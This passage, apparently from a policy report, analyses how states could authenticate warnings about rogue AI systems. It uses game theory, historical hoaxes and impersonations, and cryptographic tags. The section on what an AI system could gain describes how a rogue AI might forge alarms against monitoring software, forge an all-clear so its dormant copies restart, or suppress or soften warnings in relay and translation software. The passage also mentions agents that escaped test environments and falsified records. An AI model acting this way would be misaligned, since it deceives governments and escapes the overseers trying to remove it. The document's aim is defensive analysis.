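For example, in 1,000 months, about 10 will have a real rogue AI, and A will send an honest warning in 8 of them. If A fabricates a warning in 5% of the other 990 months, B will also receive about 50 false ones. About 8 in 58 warnings are then true, so p is about 14%. If A fabricates warnings in 10% of those months, B will receive 99 false ones, and p falls to about 7.5%.

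B should act when the damage it expects to avert, p × e × L, is greater than the harm the shutdown would cause, C. With these numbers, p must be above C/(eL), or 10%. At a lying rate of 5%, B should act even though six warnings in seven are false, because a real rogue AI would do so much harm. B should stop acting on warnings once the lying rate passes about 7.3%, so it should not act at a lying rate of 10%.

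This situation is unstable. If B acted on every warning, A would gain 5 and lose 1 from each lie, and would lie as often as it could. B would then ignore all warnings, so A would lose 1 from each lie, gain nothing, and stop lying. B would then have reason to trust warnings again. The only stable outcome is what game theorists call a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides vary their behavior unpredictably and neither can do better by changing its own behavior alone.

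At that point A lies in 7.3% of the months without a rogue AI, which makes B indifferent between acting on a warning and ignoring it. B acts on just enough warnings to make A indifferent between lying and not lying. A lie gains A an average of G times the chance that B acts, and A loses D by lying, so the two balance when B acts on D/G of the warnings, which is 20% with these numbers. Because B cannot tell true warnings from false ones, it ignores four out of every five real emergencies that A reports.

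A's lies bring it no net benefit, and B does no better on average than if it ignored every warning, because the benefit of stopping real emergencies exactly offsets the losses from unnecessary shutdowns. If A could never lie, B would act on every warning, and its net benefit after subtracting the losses from shutdowns would be about 36% of the damage it expects from rogue AIs. A's ability to lie eliminates that benefit, and A also loses if the rogue AIs that B ignores later spread across the front.

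### Cheap talk and the cost of lying

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that such messages carry no information if the sender wants the receiver to do the same thing whether or not the message is true. A always wants the data centers off, so if A lost nothing by lying, B would learn nothing from A's warnings. In the model, B likewise acts on 0% of warnings when D is zero.

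Words can carry some information when the two sides' interests partly align. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something the receiver does not and whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's. They showed that the sender will reveal only a range in which the truth lies, and that communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

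In a simple version of their model, the seriousness of an emergency ranges from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. B would like to shut down the matching share of its computers, so 30% for an emergency of 0.3. A always wants B to shut down 10 percentage points more than that. If B believed exact figures, A would exaggerate every one. But A can still credibly send two vague messages, "mild" for anything below 0.3 and "serious" for anything above it. B responds to "mild" by shutting down 15% of its computers and to "serious" by shutting down 65%, the averages for the two ranges. When the true level is exactly 0.3, A would like 40%, midway between the two responses, so either message suits it equally. Below 0.3 it prefers to say "mild" and above 0.3 "serious", so it has no reason to lie. If A wanted B to shut down at least 25 points more than B would like, B could not rely on even these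 two messages.

Two friendly governments might differ by 10 points, and enemies at war probably differ by far more. B could therefore learn little from A's words alone about how serious an emergency was, however exact A's figures looked.

Wolitzky gives another example that may be of more use to B. A seller has two goods, knows which is better and cares only that the buyer takes one. The seller can credibly say which is better, because it would gain nothing by lying. Similarly, if A would benefit equally from the loss of either data center, it has no reason to lie about which one to inspect first. B could follow that advice without believing that a rogue AI exists. But even a slight preference between the two, perhaps because one serves B's air defenses, would give A a reason to lie again. Wolitzky raises a similar doubt about how robust these results are.

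*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) examines what happens when bigger lies have bigger drawbacks for the sender, such as a penalty if somebody later checks the facts, the effort of faking evidence, or a dislike of lying. Messages then carry real information, but nearly every sender exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts what it reads, so a sender who told the plain truth would seem to be describing something milder. An honest drafter in A's foreign ministry might have changed "may have escaped control" to "has escaped control" for this reason. Kartik also finds that serious news remains hard to tell from very serious news, because senders of both use the strongest words available, as a sender warning of a rogue AI usually would.

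### Which assumptions carry the result

The finding that B ignores most true warnings depends much more on some of the model's assumptions than on others. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | A's lying rate at equilibrium | Share of true warnings B acts on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 20% |
| Rogue AIs are ten times rarer (r = 0.1%) | 0.7% | 20% |
| A rogue AI does five times the damage (L = 100) | 40% | 20% |
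| Lying costs A three times as much (D = 3) | 7.3% | 60% |
| B can expose half of all lies before acting | 14.5% | 40% |

Surprisingly, a more dangerous rogue AI does not make B more likely to act. A responds to B's greater fear by lying more, until B is undecided again. But if L rises above about 250, B should act even if A lies every month. B would then be very easy to exploit, like any government that believed every claim about a sufficiently terrible danger, and would spend the whole war shutting things down on A's instructions.

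The result depends mostly on how D, A's loss from each lie, compares with G, its gain from a successful one. If D were larger than G, A would never lie, and B could act on every warning. Anything that increases the loss or reduces the gain would help, including a smaller shutdown by B. In the model, B can only shut down fully or do nothing, but in practice it could take partial and reversible steps.

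B's ability to check a warning is nearly as important. The model assumes that B must decide before it can examine its servers. If B's engineers could expose half of all lies in time, without rejecting any true warnings, B could act on twice the share of true warnings. If they could expose more than four in five lies, A would no longer gain from lying. The Olympic analysts found the forged header within days, so engineers may be able to expose planted files in time, but it would be much harder to expose a lie that used real agents A secretly controlled.

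The model also fixes A's rate of honest warnings at 80%, which is probably too high. Sending a true warning exposes A's spying on B's networks, and A has little reason to reveal that if B ignores four warnings in five. If A sent honest warnings only 40% of the time, B would stop acting on warnings once the lying rate passed about 3.6%, half the earlier figure. B's distrust would then make honest warnings rarer, giving B more reason to distrust the warnings it received.

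Finally, the model leaves out the fact that a real enemy would remember the last false alarm. Suppose that B trusts A completely until it catches A in a lie, and then ignores A for good. Suppose also that A saves 10 whenever B acts on a true warning, because the agents would otherwise have spread to A. Trust is then worth 0.08 a month to A, since A gives honest warnings in only 0.8% of months. One successful lie gains A a net 4, so A would need 50 months of trust to make up for forgoing it, which is longer than many wars last. If the chance of a real rogue AI rose to 10% a month, A would need only five months.

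## Impersonation by an enemy, a third party or an AI system

So far we have assumed that state A really sent the warning, and that the fear of getting caught restrained it a little. Someone impersonating A is much less restrained. If B believes the forgery, the forger gets the shutdown, and if B realizes the warning is false, it may well blame A. In the model's terms, D is close to zero for the forger, because A suffers the consequences of the lie. If the forger mainly wants the two enemies to distrust each other, even a failed forgery may achieve that.

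### The hoax call of November 2008

On November 26, 2008, ten gunmen attacked hotels, a train station and other sites in Mumbai. They killed 172 people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax-call claim*. India blamed a militant group operating from Pakistan. Late on November 28, someone called the office of Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, claiming to be Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister.

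The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which broke the story, reported that the procedure for such calls required the president's staff to write down the number and the message, consult the foreign ministry, involve the high commission (the equivalent of an embassy between Commonwealth countries) and then call back. Because tension was so high, senior staff skipped these steps and put the call through. Zardari tried to be conciliatory, but the caller threatened military action unless Pakistan moved at once against the people behind the attacks.

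Pakistan's air force went on its highest alert and flew patrols with live ammunition. A special plane went to Delhi to collect the foreign minister, Shah Mehmood Qureshi, who already had a seat on a flight home that evening. One security official told reporters that tens of thousands of troops might move from the Afghan border to the Indian one.

Pakistan also called Washington. The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, was surprised, because Indian officials had been telling her they wanted to calm things down. She tried to reach Mukherjee, failed, and began to wonder whether he was avoiding her because India was preparing for war. According to NDTV's *Post 26/11, Condoleezza panicked when she couldn't reach Pranab*, which draws on Rice's memoir, he eventually called back from his constituency, where he was campaigning. He asked her whether he would be outside New Delhi if India were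 about to launch a war. By late on November 29, about 24 hours after the hoax call, the alarm had subsided.

An impostor had also called Washington. The State Department's operations center screened out a call for Rice, and White House staff refused to connect a suspicious caller to President Bush. *The Unfinished Crisis*, the Stimson Center's study of how Washington handled the attacks, reports that the White House caller turned out to be the man who had spoken to Zardari. A State Department official thought the same man might have made the call for Rice.

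### Who made the call

Pakistan stood by its account of the call for days. On December 6 its information minister, Sherry Rehman, said that staff had verified the call and that the caller ID showed an official number at India's Ministry of External Affairs. Dawn (2008) noted that she avoided saying whether the caller was Mukherjee. The newspaper also reported that a top official in Islamabad had admitted that staff skipped the procedure, which contradicts her account.

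India told the Americans that the call had not come from any of the ministry's numbers, and hinted that someone had manipulated the caller ID. In the *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), Mukherjee said he had not spoken to Zardari since May. He accused people in Pakistan of using the story to divert attention from the attacks. Dawn relayed an unsourced Indian newspaper report that diplomats in New Delhi saw the story as disinformation by Pakistan's intelligence service.

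India denied the call, but its officials initially gave the US conflicting accounts. US Embassy New Delhi's *Mumbai Terror Attacks* (2008), a confidential cable, reports that a senior ministry official told a US diplomat on December 1 that Mukherjee had called Zardari. Later that day, India's national security adviser told the ambassador that Mukherjee had not. The official corrected herself on December 3. The embassy suspected an honest mistake. Mukherjee's office had prepared notes in case Zardari called the prime minister and Mukherjee had to take the call, and the official had probably inferred from the notes that Mukherjee and Zardari had spoken.

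Mukherjee did call Qureshi that evening. According to India, he read out agreed talking points and made no threats, and The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* says that Qureshi confirmed this at a press conference. But Rice remembered Mukherjee telling her that he had said Pakistan was "leaving us no choice but to go to war", and that Qureshi had misunderstood these stern words. If her memory is right, the impostor's threat closely resembled what the real minister had told Qureshi the same evening, so Zardari's staff could not have spotted the hoax by asking whether it sounded like something India would say.

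Mukherjee's personal denial did not convince Zardari either. In *WikiLeaks and me* (Dawn, 2011), the Indian television interviewer Karan Thapar recalls that on November 29 Zardari told him about the call. Thapar told Mukherjee, who said he had made no such call. India's high commissioner in Islamabad then asked Thapar to pass Mukherjee's assurance on to Zardari, who chuckled and said the call was no hoax because Pakistan had noted the number.

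A year after the attacks, unnamed investigators offered an explanation for that number. Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* identifies the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant whom Pakistan had arrested for the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. He had a secret mobile phone and a British SIM card in his prison in Hyderabad, Pakistan. (The Hindu puts him in Karachi, but a prison official told Dawn that he had moved Sheikh there later.) Sheikh first called Mukherjee's office, pretending to be Zardari. Indian officials started checking the call and told him that the minister would be in touch soon. Sheikh then called Zardari and Pakistan's army chief. The investigators concluded that the call from the Indian ministry's number was made by Indian officials checking Sheikh's first call.

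If they are right, Indian officials responded properly to a suspicious call, but their response left a genuine ministry number in Pakistan's records, which became the best evidence that the hoax was real.

There are reasons to doubt this account. It conflicts with India's statement that nobody had called from the ministry's numbers, and Pakistan's military spokesman found the report unbelievable. A prison official confirmed only that staff had found phones and SIM cards on Sheikh. The investigators said they had solved the case within hours and that agents had raided the prison on November 29, yet the information minister was still defending the number a week later, possibly because she had not been told.

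The table shows how each check fared, taking Dawn's later account as correct.

| Event | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheikh calls Mukherjee's office as Zardari | Indian officials verify the caller before connecting him | He never reached Mukherjee, but the check left a misleading number in Pakistan |
| Sheikh calls Zardari as Mukherjee | Staff take a message, consult diplomats and call back | Staff skipped the procedure, though the government said otherwise |
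| Pakistan looks up the number | Caller ID | It pointed to the ministry and made the hoax more convincing |
| An impostor asks for Rice and Bush | Operators screen the calls | The screening worked |
| Rice calls Mukherjee | Call-back to the supposed sender | It worked eventually, but his silence looked like preparation for war |
| US diplomats ask the Indian ministry | A question to a senior official | She wrongly confirmed the call and corrected herself two days later |

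For B, the last two rows matter most. If B asked A's foreign ministry whether the note was genuine, the answer would be reliable only if the person giving it knew whether A had sent the note, and a slow answer might frighten B more than the note had. B should quote the note and say that it is checking it, so that A does not mistake the check for a new warning.

### Prank calls to other leaders

Sheikh was one of several impostors to reach senior politicians. Walker (2022), in *Playing Telephone*, compiled a database for the Institute for Security and Technology of 20 occasions since 2003 when impostors reached national leaders and other senior politicians. A pair of Russian comedians who call themselves Vovan and Lexus were responsible for 13 of these and possibly a fourteenth. They or other pranksters reached Emmanuel Macron, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Justin Trudeau and Donald Trump. Two radio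 presenters from Miami reached Hugo Chávez by pretending to be Fidel Castro, and then reached Castro by pretending to be Chávez's officials.

Walker found that the lapses were mostly procedural. Before a March 2022 call to Ben Wallace, then Britain's defense secretary, someone claiming to be an aide at the Ukrainian embassy emailed a request to a government department, which forwarded it to the defense ministry. Officials have less reason to question a request from another department than one from a stranger. The same could happen with A's note, since B's foreign ministry would receive it from N, and B's crisis committee would receive it from the foreign ministry. Officials at each stage might assume that the previous office had checked it.

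Walker suggests that leaders also tend to overestimate how well they know each other and may not notice an unfamiliar voice or an odd choice of words. India said that Mukherjee had never spoken to Zardari by telephone, so Zardari could hardly have compared the caller's voice with Mukherjee's.

The British government blamed the Russian state for the calls to its ministers, but the comedians say they act alone. Walker finds both possibilities worrying, because either a hostile government can easily place false calls to leaders or people can do it without a government's help. The other pranksters listed seem to have had no state backing, which suggests that such calls are not very hard to place.

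The database covers only a subset of successful calls, so nobody can use it to calculate how often officials let an impostor through. It is also biased toward comedians, who release their recordings for publicity, while a spy who had fooled a president would keep quiet. It omits even the call to Zardari, which had much worse consequences than most of the pranks. Walker recommends better screening, encrypted links between leaders and voice recognition software.

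### False orders over the radio

A forger of a rogue AI warning has a harder task than a prank caller, who usually wants a conversation, because the forger wants people to switch off things they need. Britain's wartime radio operations are a useful comparison because they tried to make Germans act against their own side.

In 1943 German ground controllers guided night fighters toward British bombers by radio. Operation Corona put false controllers on the same frequencies. Rugby Radio Station's *Top Secret* explains the routine. When a German controller came on the air, listeners at Kingsdown, in England, noted the frequency. Engineers at Rugby had less than two minutes to tune a powerful transmitter to it. They sent a weak signal first, so that another station could confirm the frequency, and went to high power when Kingsdown was ready. German speakers at Kingsdown then gave the pilots misleading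 instructions.

According to SMU's *Operation Corona*, many of the false controllers were German Jews who had escaped to Britain. They told pilots to land immediately, fly to another patrol area or follow a wrong course. The first attempt came during a raid on Kassel on the night of October 22, and TracesOfWar's *Now It Can Be Told* describes chaos among the Germans before the raid ended. British stations used the method on every raid from November 3, which suggests their commanders thought it worked, but nobody knows how many bomber crews it saved.

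The Germans tried using women as controllers, but this identified the real controllers only briefly, because the British promptly found German-speaking women to imitate them. FCDO Services' *Aspidistra* tells the same story about a related operation called Dartboard, so it is unclear which operation prompted the change. A pilot who heard two controllers giving opposite orders might know that one was an impostor but not where to fly, and so lose the few minutes in which he could have found the bombers. B's committee would be in a similar position if it received a warning in the morning and a note withdrawing it in the afternoon.

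Dartboard used Aspidistra, a 600-kilowatt transmitter in the south of England that could change frequency in a fraction of a second. German radio stations went off the air during air raids. Because the British knew their own bombers' flight plans, they could predict when a station would go silent, take over its frequency and continue broadcasting in its place. According to *Black Boomerang* (2019), an online summary of the memoir by Sefton Delmer, who ran the broadcasts, the announcers copied the rhythm and intonation of the real ones. Late in the war, the British aimed to drive civilians onto the roads to block the German army's retreat. Delmer had also wanted to announce a false ceasefire, but his superiors refused.

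According to Rowen (2003), a paper for the New York Military Affairs Symposium, Aspidistra broke into the Berlin and Hamburg frequencies on March 30, 1945, to warn that the Allies were sending false telephone orders from towns they had captured. The message said that nobody should act on a telephoned instruction without calling the supposed source to confirm it. This was sensible advice, and it would have helped Zardari's staff. But if every German office had followed it, the extra calls would have delayed real orders and overloaded a telephone network that was already half crippled.

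This trick could work against B too. N's embassy can handle a limited number of messages a day, and an enemy could send many easily made forgeries to use up the time of the people who check them. B therefore needs either a call-back rule quick enough to keep up with heavy use or a way to reject the crudest forgeries without contacting A.

On April 9 the false announcers told people they would be safe from air attack in seven zones in central and southern Germany. German stations responded with repeated warnings that the enemy was broadcasting counterfeit instructions, and introduced what followed as an official announcement. The British put exactly the same warning before their own false messages. Because the British could broadcast on the same frequency, the Germans could not use it to tell listeners which announcements were genuine.

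It is hard to know how many people obeyed, because the British destroyed nearly all the records and dropped a plan to survey Germans after the war. Rowen found mostly anecdotes. In one, a Nazi official complained in a letter of March 29, 1945, that enemy announcements in German transmissions were finishing off the army's fighting spirit. He wrote a day before the false telephone warning, so he must have meant other broadcasts, and he had an obvious reason to blame the enemy for the collapse around him. The summary of Delmer's memoir claims that the broadcasts were a "pushover" and that Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, gave up the contest, but Delmer was not a neutral witness.

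### A hoax that friends passed on

The victims of a false warning may also spread it in good faith. In spring 2002, an email told people to search their computers for a file called jdbgmgr.exe, which had a teddy bear icon. It claimed the file was a virus that would lie dormant for 14 days before doing damage, and told them to delete it and alert everyone in their address books. The file was a harmless part of Microsoft's Java software. Bekker (2002), in *Hoax Circulating About Java File*, reported that the security company Sophos had received thousands of inquiries in a week, and that Microsoft had published instructions for repairing computers after the deletion.

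Smagorinsky's *Re: FW: VIRUS ALERT* (2002) preserves one chain of these emails from May 22. An employee in the technology office of Philadelphia's schools sent the warning at 10:10 a.m. Before noon someone at the University of Pennsylvania had forwarded it to dozens of people, and another academic passed it on at 12:45 p.m. All three said they had looked for the file and found it.

They had found it because Windows installs it. The hoax included a test that anyone could perform and that nearly every healthy computer would fail. It also said the leading antivirus programs could not detect the virus, so a clean scan would not reassure anybody. The senders were colleagues with nothing to gain, so readers who considered their motives would have trusted them.

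Smagorinsky ended this chain at about 1:30 by pasting in a notice from the security company Symantec, which had first reported the hoax almost six weeks earlier. According to the notice, a fake email in Symantec's name offered information about the hoax and seemed to exploit a known weakness to download malicious material.

Nobody seems to have counted the deleted files, but Sophos did count reports of hoaxes. This hoax accounted for 22% of them in November 2002, according to Help Net Security's *Sophos: Top 10 Viruses and Hoaxes in November 2002*. Help Net Security reported that it still topped the list in December, for the eighth month. Sophos advised businesses to have employees send every virus warning to one nominated person for checking, instead of to each other.

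If A's note gave B a list of suspicious files, B's engineers should look for the same files on a few computers that could not have been infected, such as new ones that have never touched a network. If the files are there too, finding them on other computers is not evidence of infection. Confirmation from B's allies may also be weak evidence, because an ally that had received the same forged list could run the same search and sincerely send B an alarming report.

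The 2002 hoax was harder to dismiss because a real virus was involved. Bekker notes that a virus called Magistr could email infected copies of jdbgmgr.exe, so a few people did have a dangerous version of the file. Someone forging a rogue AI warning in late 2026 could also cite real incidents, since several companies have reported AI agents escaping their test environments.

### Cloned voices

Delmer needed trained announcers and the most powerful medium-wave transmitter in the world, but the equivalent is now much cheaper. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) lists several wartime examples. Hackers broke into a Ukrainian news website, which then carried a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy urging surrender. In 2023, hackers broke into broadcasts in Russian border regions and aired a fake announcement of martial law by Vladimir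 Putin.

In May 2025, during fighting between India and Pakistan, a fake recording of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated on social media. Beaty thinks such posts could have raised the risk of escalation before people debunked them, but does not report that any official acted on the clip. It is therefore weaker evidence that impersonation can provoke a military response than the 2008 call, which used no AI but reached the president directly and put fighter planes in the air. A recording like this would be more dangerous if somebody sent it to a government privately, because outsiders could not debunk it.

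Impostors also use private messages. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (December 2025) warned that people had been posing as cabinet members, White House officials and members of Congress since at least 2023. They sent texts and AI-generated voice messages, discussed a subject the target knew well, and almost immediately suggested moving to an encrypted app. Some then asked for money, passport copies or an introduction to someone else. An introduction would be particularly useful to a forger, because the next victim would hear about the impostor from a real acquaintance.

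The FBI warns that cloned voices can sound nearly identical to known contacts and that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify. It still advises people to listen for odd wording and delays, which may catch a careless impostor. But its notice gives no figures for how often listeners detect clones or how often impostors succeed, and it would be unwise to risk a data center on a listener's judgment. The FBI's better advice is to find the person's number independently and call it, which works equally well however good the imitation is. Automated checks on voices and faces could help on a hotline, but they cannot replace that call.

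Beaty explains that good fakes also give people an excuse to reject real recordings, an effect legal scholars call the liar's dividend. If A sent B a video of its minister describing the rogue agents, any general in B who opposed a shutdown could claim the video was AI-generated.

### What an AI system could gain

An AI system might forge messages because a government told it to, doing the work of Delmer's team for less money. A rogue AI could also forge them for reasons of its own. The agents in the July 2026 break-in falsified some of their records, but that is only weak evidence that an AI would try to deceive a foreign ministry.

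Suppose, though, that a rogue AI has copies in both A and B and would be less able to pursue its goal if engineers deleted them. It could try to interfere with the warnings in three ways.

**A forged alarm about a rival.** The AI could warn B, in A's name, about a competitor for computing power, as the ministry's AI did in the earlier example. It might gain more by accusing a harmless system that B uses to monitor its networks, since B would then shut down the program most likely to find it. An email in the name of one of A's officials might be enough to reach N's embassy, as a similar email was enough to reach Ben Wallace. To keep a call to A's ministry from exposing the forgery, the AI would also need control of the ministry's communications. For the warning to pass an inspection by B's engineers, the AI would need either traces on B's servers or a rival that really was misbehaving. The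 alarm would also put the AI at risk by sending engineers to look for rogue AIs.

A rogue AI could forge an all-clear about itself. Suppose A has sent a true warning and B has disconnected its two data centers. Twenty hours later, the AI sends B a second note in A's name, claiming that the agents belonged to a contractor's test and withdrawing the request with apologies. If B reconnected the machines before cleaning them, any dormant copies of the AI could restart. The AI would have to know about the first warning and roughly what it contained, so it would need to read messages somewhere along the route as well as insert one.

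People believe an all-clear on less evidence than an alarm, because most of them want it to be true. B's hospitals want their computers back, and its generals want their air defenses back. Beaty reports that during a tsunami alert in July 2025, the chatbot Grok wrongly told users that the authorities had canceled the alerts. This appears to have been an error, but it shows that an AI system can issue a false all-clear without breaking into anything if people already ask it for news. Beaty recommends that authorities sign their all-clears and announce them as deliberately as the original warning.

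B would have good reason to be stricter with the second note than with the first. Staying offline another day to check the note would mean losing a day of service, whereas reconnecting an infected data center might let the AI spread again.

**A suppressed warning.** The AI could stop A's note from arriving. This would gain it the most time, since B would not search for anything, and it would not have to imitate a minister or plant files. It would only need to control one system that every copy of the note passed through, such as the software N's embassy uses for its cables. Weakening the note's wording might be enough. An AI translation tool could change "has escaped control" back to "may have escaped control", undoing the drafter's exaggeration, and B's desk officer might then file the note with the others.

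Suppression is also the hardest of the three to notice, because B cannot examine a note that it never received. A would notice only that B had not replied, and might take the silence for a refusal or a sign of guilt, as Rice briefly did with Mukherjee's. Delivering the warning on paper would help, because it bypasses much of the software. A courier can hand the note to an ambassador, who reads it aloud in B's foreign ministry. The AI might still hide the agents' activity from A's analysts, so that the warning is never written.

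All three plans could require the AI to break into well-protected computers. The agents of July 2026 broke into Hugging Face's systems, but the company disclosed the intrusion within days. An AI suppressing a warning would have to stay hidden until the warning no longer mattered, and a foreign ministry might watch its systems more closely than a company does.

Some of the access might not require a break-in. If N's embassy used an AI system to translate or encrypt its cables, as A's ministry did in the earlier example, that system could already alter or withhold them.

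## What ciphers and signatures can prove about a relayed message

Anyone who handles A's note on its way through N can alter it unnoticed if the note contains nothing B can check. Governments were adding checks to their messages long before they had computers. The methods vary widely, but all rely on something A and B arranged in advance.

### Codebooks and couriers

For much of the telegraph age, diplomats used codebooks that gave a number for each word. In one German code from the First World War, 67893 stood for Mexico and 5905 for war, and clerks spelled out Arizona in four pieces.

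A message in the right code was some evidence that the sender had the codebook. Ministries numbered their telegrams so that an extra or missing one would stand out. Two offices could also agree on a check group, a word or number that every genuine message would contain in a certain place.

The books and lists still had to travel safely. In 1916 Germany sent its Washington embassy a secret key aboard a cargo submarine, according to a German inquiry translated in *The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in a journal of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The embassy kept its codes in an old cabinet with a worn combination lock, and nobody had changed the combination since 1902.

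### The Zimmermann telegram

In January 1917 Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent his envoy in Mexico a coded telegram telling him to offer Mexico an alliance, and support in reconquering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, if the United States entered the war. Britain obtained the telegram and gave it to the American ambassador in London, Walter Page. Americans had good reason to suspect a forgery, since Britain was at war with Germany and wanted the United States to join.

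Britain had cut Germany's transatlantic cable on the first day of the war, so Germany asked the American embassy in Berlin to forward the coded telegram. German officials told the ambassador that it concerned the Allies' response to President Wilson. The Americans could not read it, and delivered it to the German embassy in Washington on January 19. The Germans there put it into an older code and telegraphed it to Mexico through an American company, Western Union, which kept a copy.

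In *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State*, dated February 24, Page told Washington how to recognize that copy. It would begin with 130, the telegram's serial number, followed by 13042, which identified the code. The third-from-last number would be 97556, for Zimmermann's signature.

American newspapers published the Zimmermann telegram on March 1, and some members of Congress objected that one of the warring powers had supplied it. The administration already believed it was real. But *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Page)* records Secretary of State Lansing's request that Page or one of his staff personally decode the copy from Washington, so that the government could say the text came from its own people. Edward Bell of the London embassy decoded it with a British Admiralty official. Their worksheet survives in DocsTeach's *Decode Worksheet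 for the Zimmermann Telegram* (1917).

The Western Union copy showed that a telegram consisting of these numbers had gone to Mexico five weeks before Page's cable, so Britain could not have invented the numbers in February. It could still have invented their meaning, because a codebook made for the purpose can turn any list of numbers into any message, and Bell's codebook came from Room 40, the Admiralty's codebreaking office.

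Such a codebook would have been hard to fake well, though, and the worksheet contains some evidence against a fake. The numbers for Mexico and war each appear three times, and the German makes sense each time. Stretches of the code also run in dictionary order: *Februar* is 13605, *fest* ("firm") is 13732, *finanziell* ("financial") is 13850 and *folgend* ("following") is 13918. Anyone fitting false meanings to numbers already on file in Washington would have had to preserve these patterns. A skeptic could also have tried the same book on other German telegrams in Western Union's files.

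Zimmermann made that unnecessary on March 3, when he admitted to American journalists that the telegram was his. The U.S. Navy's *H-Gram 001* calls his admission "somewhat" inexplicable. It was better evidence than the worksheet because it did not depend on a British codebook.

B could make the same two checks the Americans made. It could ask N for the copy that N's embassy made when A's courier handed over the note, and compare that copy with what the ambassador delivered. B's officials should also do any decoding themselves, with keys that did not come from N.

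Neither check would have protected the translation. The German inquiry compared the original telegram with the English version in the newspapers and found that "generous" financial support had become "general" support. It also found that Germany's agreement that Mexico should reconquer its lost territory had become a flat statement that Mexico was to do so. Page's translation had both points right, so the wording must have changed after it left him. A would be wise to write its note in both its own language and B's, and to protect both versions, so that B doesn't need a translation from N.

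The inquiry was less successful at finding the leak. Britain had reconstructed most of the older code and could read nearly all of the message, but the inquiry blamed a traitor. It thought it improbable that anyone had deciphered the telegram, partly because the published text had no gaps. If an enemy or an AI system were using A's keys, A's ministry might likewise not know, and might assure B in good faith that the keys were safe.

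### A missing check in the Netherlands

A security check also fails if the receiver ignores it. In March 1942 German counterintelligence officers in The Hague arrested Huub Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator for the Special Operations Executive (SOE), a British agency that organized sabotage in occupied Europe, and made him keep transmitting to London. SOE gave its operators a security check, a deliberate mistake to include in every genuine message and leave out under enemy control. Lauwers later said he had persuaded the Germans that his check was a misspelling of "stop", which let him omit the real one.

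London accepted his messages anyway and kept arranging parachute drops, and the Germans met the agents as they landed. They captured more than fifty agents, most of whom died in concentration camps, and used some of the agents' radios to continue the deception. The Germans called the operation the Englandspiel, or England game, and ended it in 1944 with a mocking message to London.

One explanation for London's mistake is that stressed operators often forgot their checks and poor reception garbled many messages, so a missing check did not seem alarming. That is reasonable for one message but not for a long series. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free operator omits the check one time in five, a captured operator always omits it, and London initially puts the chance of capture at 5%. One missing check raises that chance to 21%, and three in a row raise it to 87%, assuming each lapse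 is independent. But an operator who had misunderstood his instructions would omit the check every time. London could have tested for that by asking him a question to which a captured operator would give a prearranged wrong answer.

B should decide in peacetime what it will do if A's note arrives without its check, because a crisis committee that already believes the note will excuse the omission. A committee that disbelieves the note could wrongly treat the missing check as proof that there is no rogue AI.

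### Why encryption is not enough

A message that nobody else can read can still be changed by someone else. This is true even of the one-time pad, a cipher that gives perfect secrecy. A and B number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and share a list of random numbers. A adds one number from the list to each letter, starting again from 0 after 25, and B subtracts the same numbers. They use each number once and then destroy it. An eavesdropper who intercepts four cipher letters learns only the message's length, because any four-letter word could have produced them under some key.

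Suppose A sends HOLD, meaning that B should leave its data centers running. Someone at N's embassy, which relays the message, knows or guesses this and wants B to read STOP. Shifting the letters of HOLD forward by 11, 5, 3 and 12 places gives STOP, and that person can apply the same shifts directly to the cipher letters.

| Step | 1st letter | 2nd letter | 3rd letter | 4th letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
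| A's message | H (7) | O (14) | L (11) | D (3) |
| A adds the secret key | 16 | 12 | 23 | 2 |
| A sends | X (23) | A (0) | I (8) | F (5) |
| The relay adds | 11 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| B receives | I (8) | F (5) | L (11) | R (17) |
| B subtracts the key and reads | S (18) | T (19) | O (14) | P (15) |

The relay never learns the key, and B reads an ordinary English word. If the relay had guessed the message wrongly, B would probably have read gibberish and become suspicious. But the relay could plausibly guess correctly, because diplomatic notes are full of standard phrases and A may well have told N what its note was about.

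Codebooks have a similar weakness. In Zimmermann's telegram, 17694 stood for "not" in a clause about what to do if Germany did not succeed in keeping the United States neutral. A telegraph clerk who knew what that number meant could have deleted it, and the envoy would then have read an instruction to offer Mexico the alliance if the United States stayed neutral.

### A tag that an outsider cannot compute

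To let B detect changes like these, A can attach a message authentication code, a short tag computed from the message and a secret key that A and B share.

A and B agree on a list of 101 possible messages, numbered 0 to 100, and on two secret numbers, a = 37 and b = 58. Message 12 means "disconnect both data centers for 72 hours". To compute the tag for message number m, A works out am + b and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101, an operation that mathematicians write as "mod 101":

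tag = 37 × 12 + 58 = 502, and 502 mod 101 = 98

A sends message 12 with the tag 98, and does not need to encrypt the message or the tag. B does the same calculation, gets 98 and accepts the message.

Somebody at N's embassy wants to replace message 12 with message 13, "disconnect both data centers for three weeks". The forger has seen that message 12 has the tag 98, which rules out all but 101 pairs of secret numbers, because for each possible a exactly one b gives 98. The tag for message 13 would be 98 + a, so each remaining pair gives a different tag, and all 101 tags are equally likely. The forger therefore has one chance in 101 of guessing the right tag, 34. The same is true of any other message on the list, because 101 is a prime number.

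The forger lacks information that a faster computer could not supply, so the method is unusually safe against an AI system that is very good at mathematics.

One chance in 101 is too high when the message could shut down a data center. If A and B use a much larger prime, such as 2¹²⁷ − 1, the forger's chance falls to about one in 170 trillion trillion trillion, and the tag is still at most 39 digits long. For a note of several pages, A would cut the text into blocks and use a longer formula. The forger's chance then rises roughly in proportion to the number of blocks, but remains negligible.

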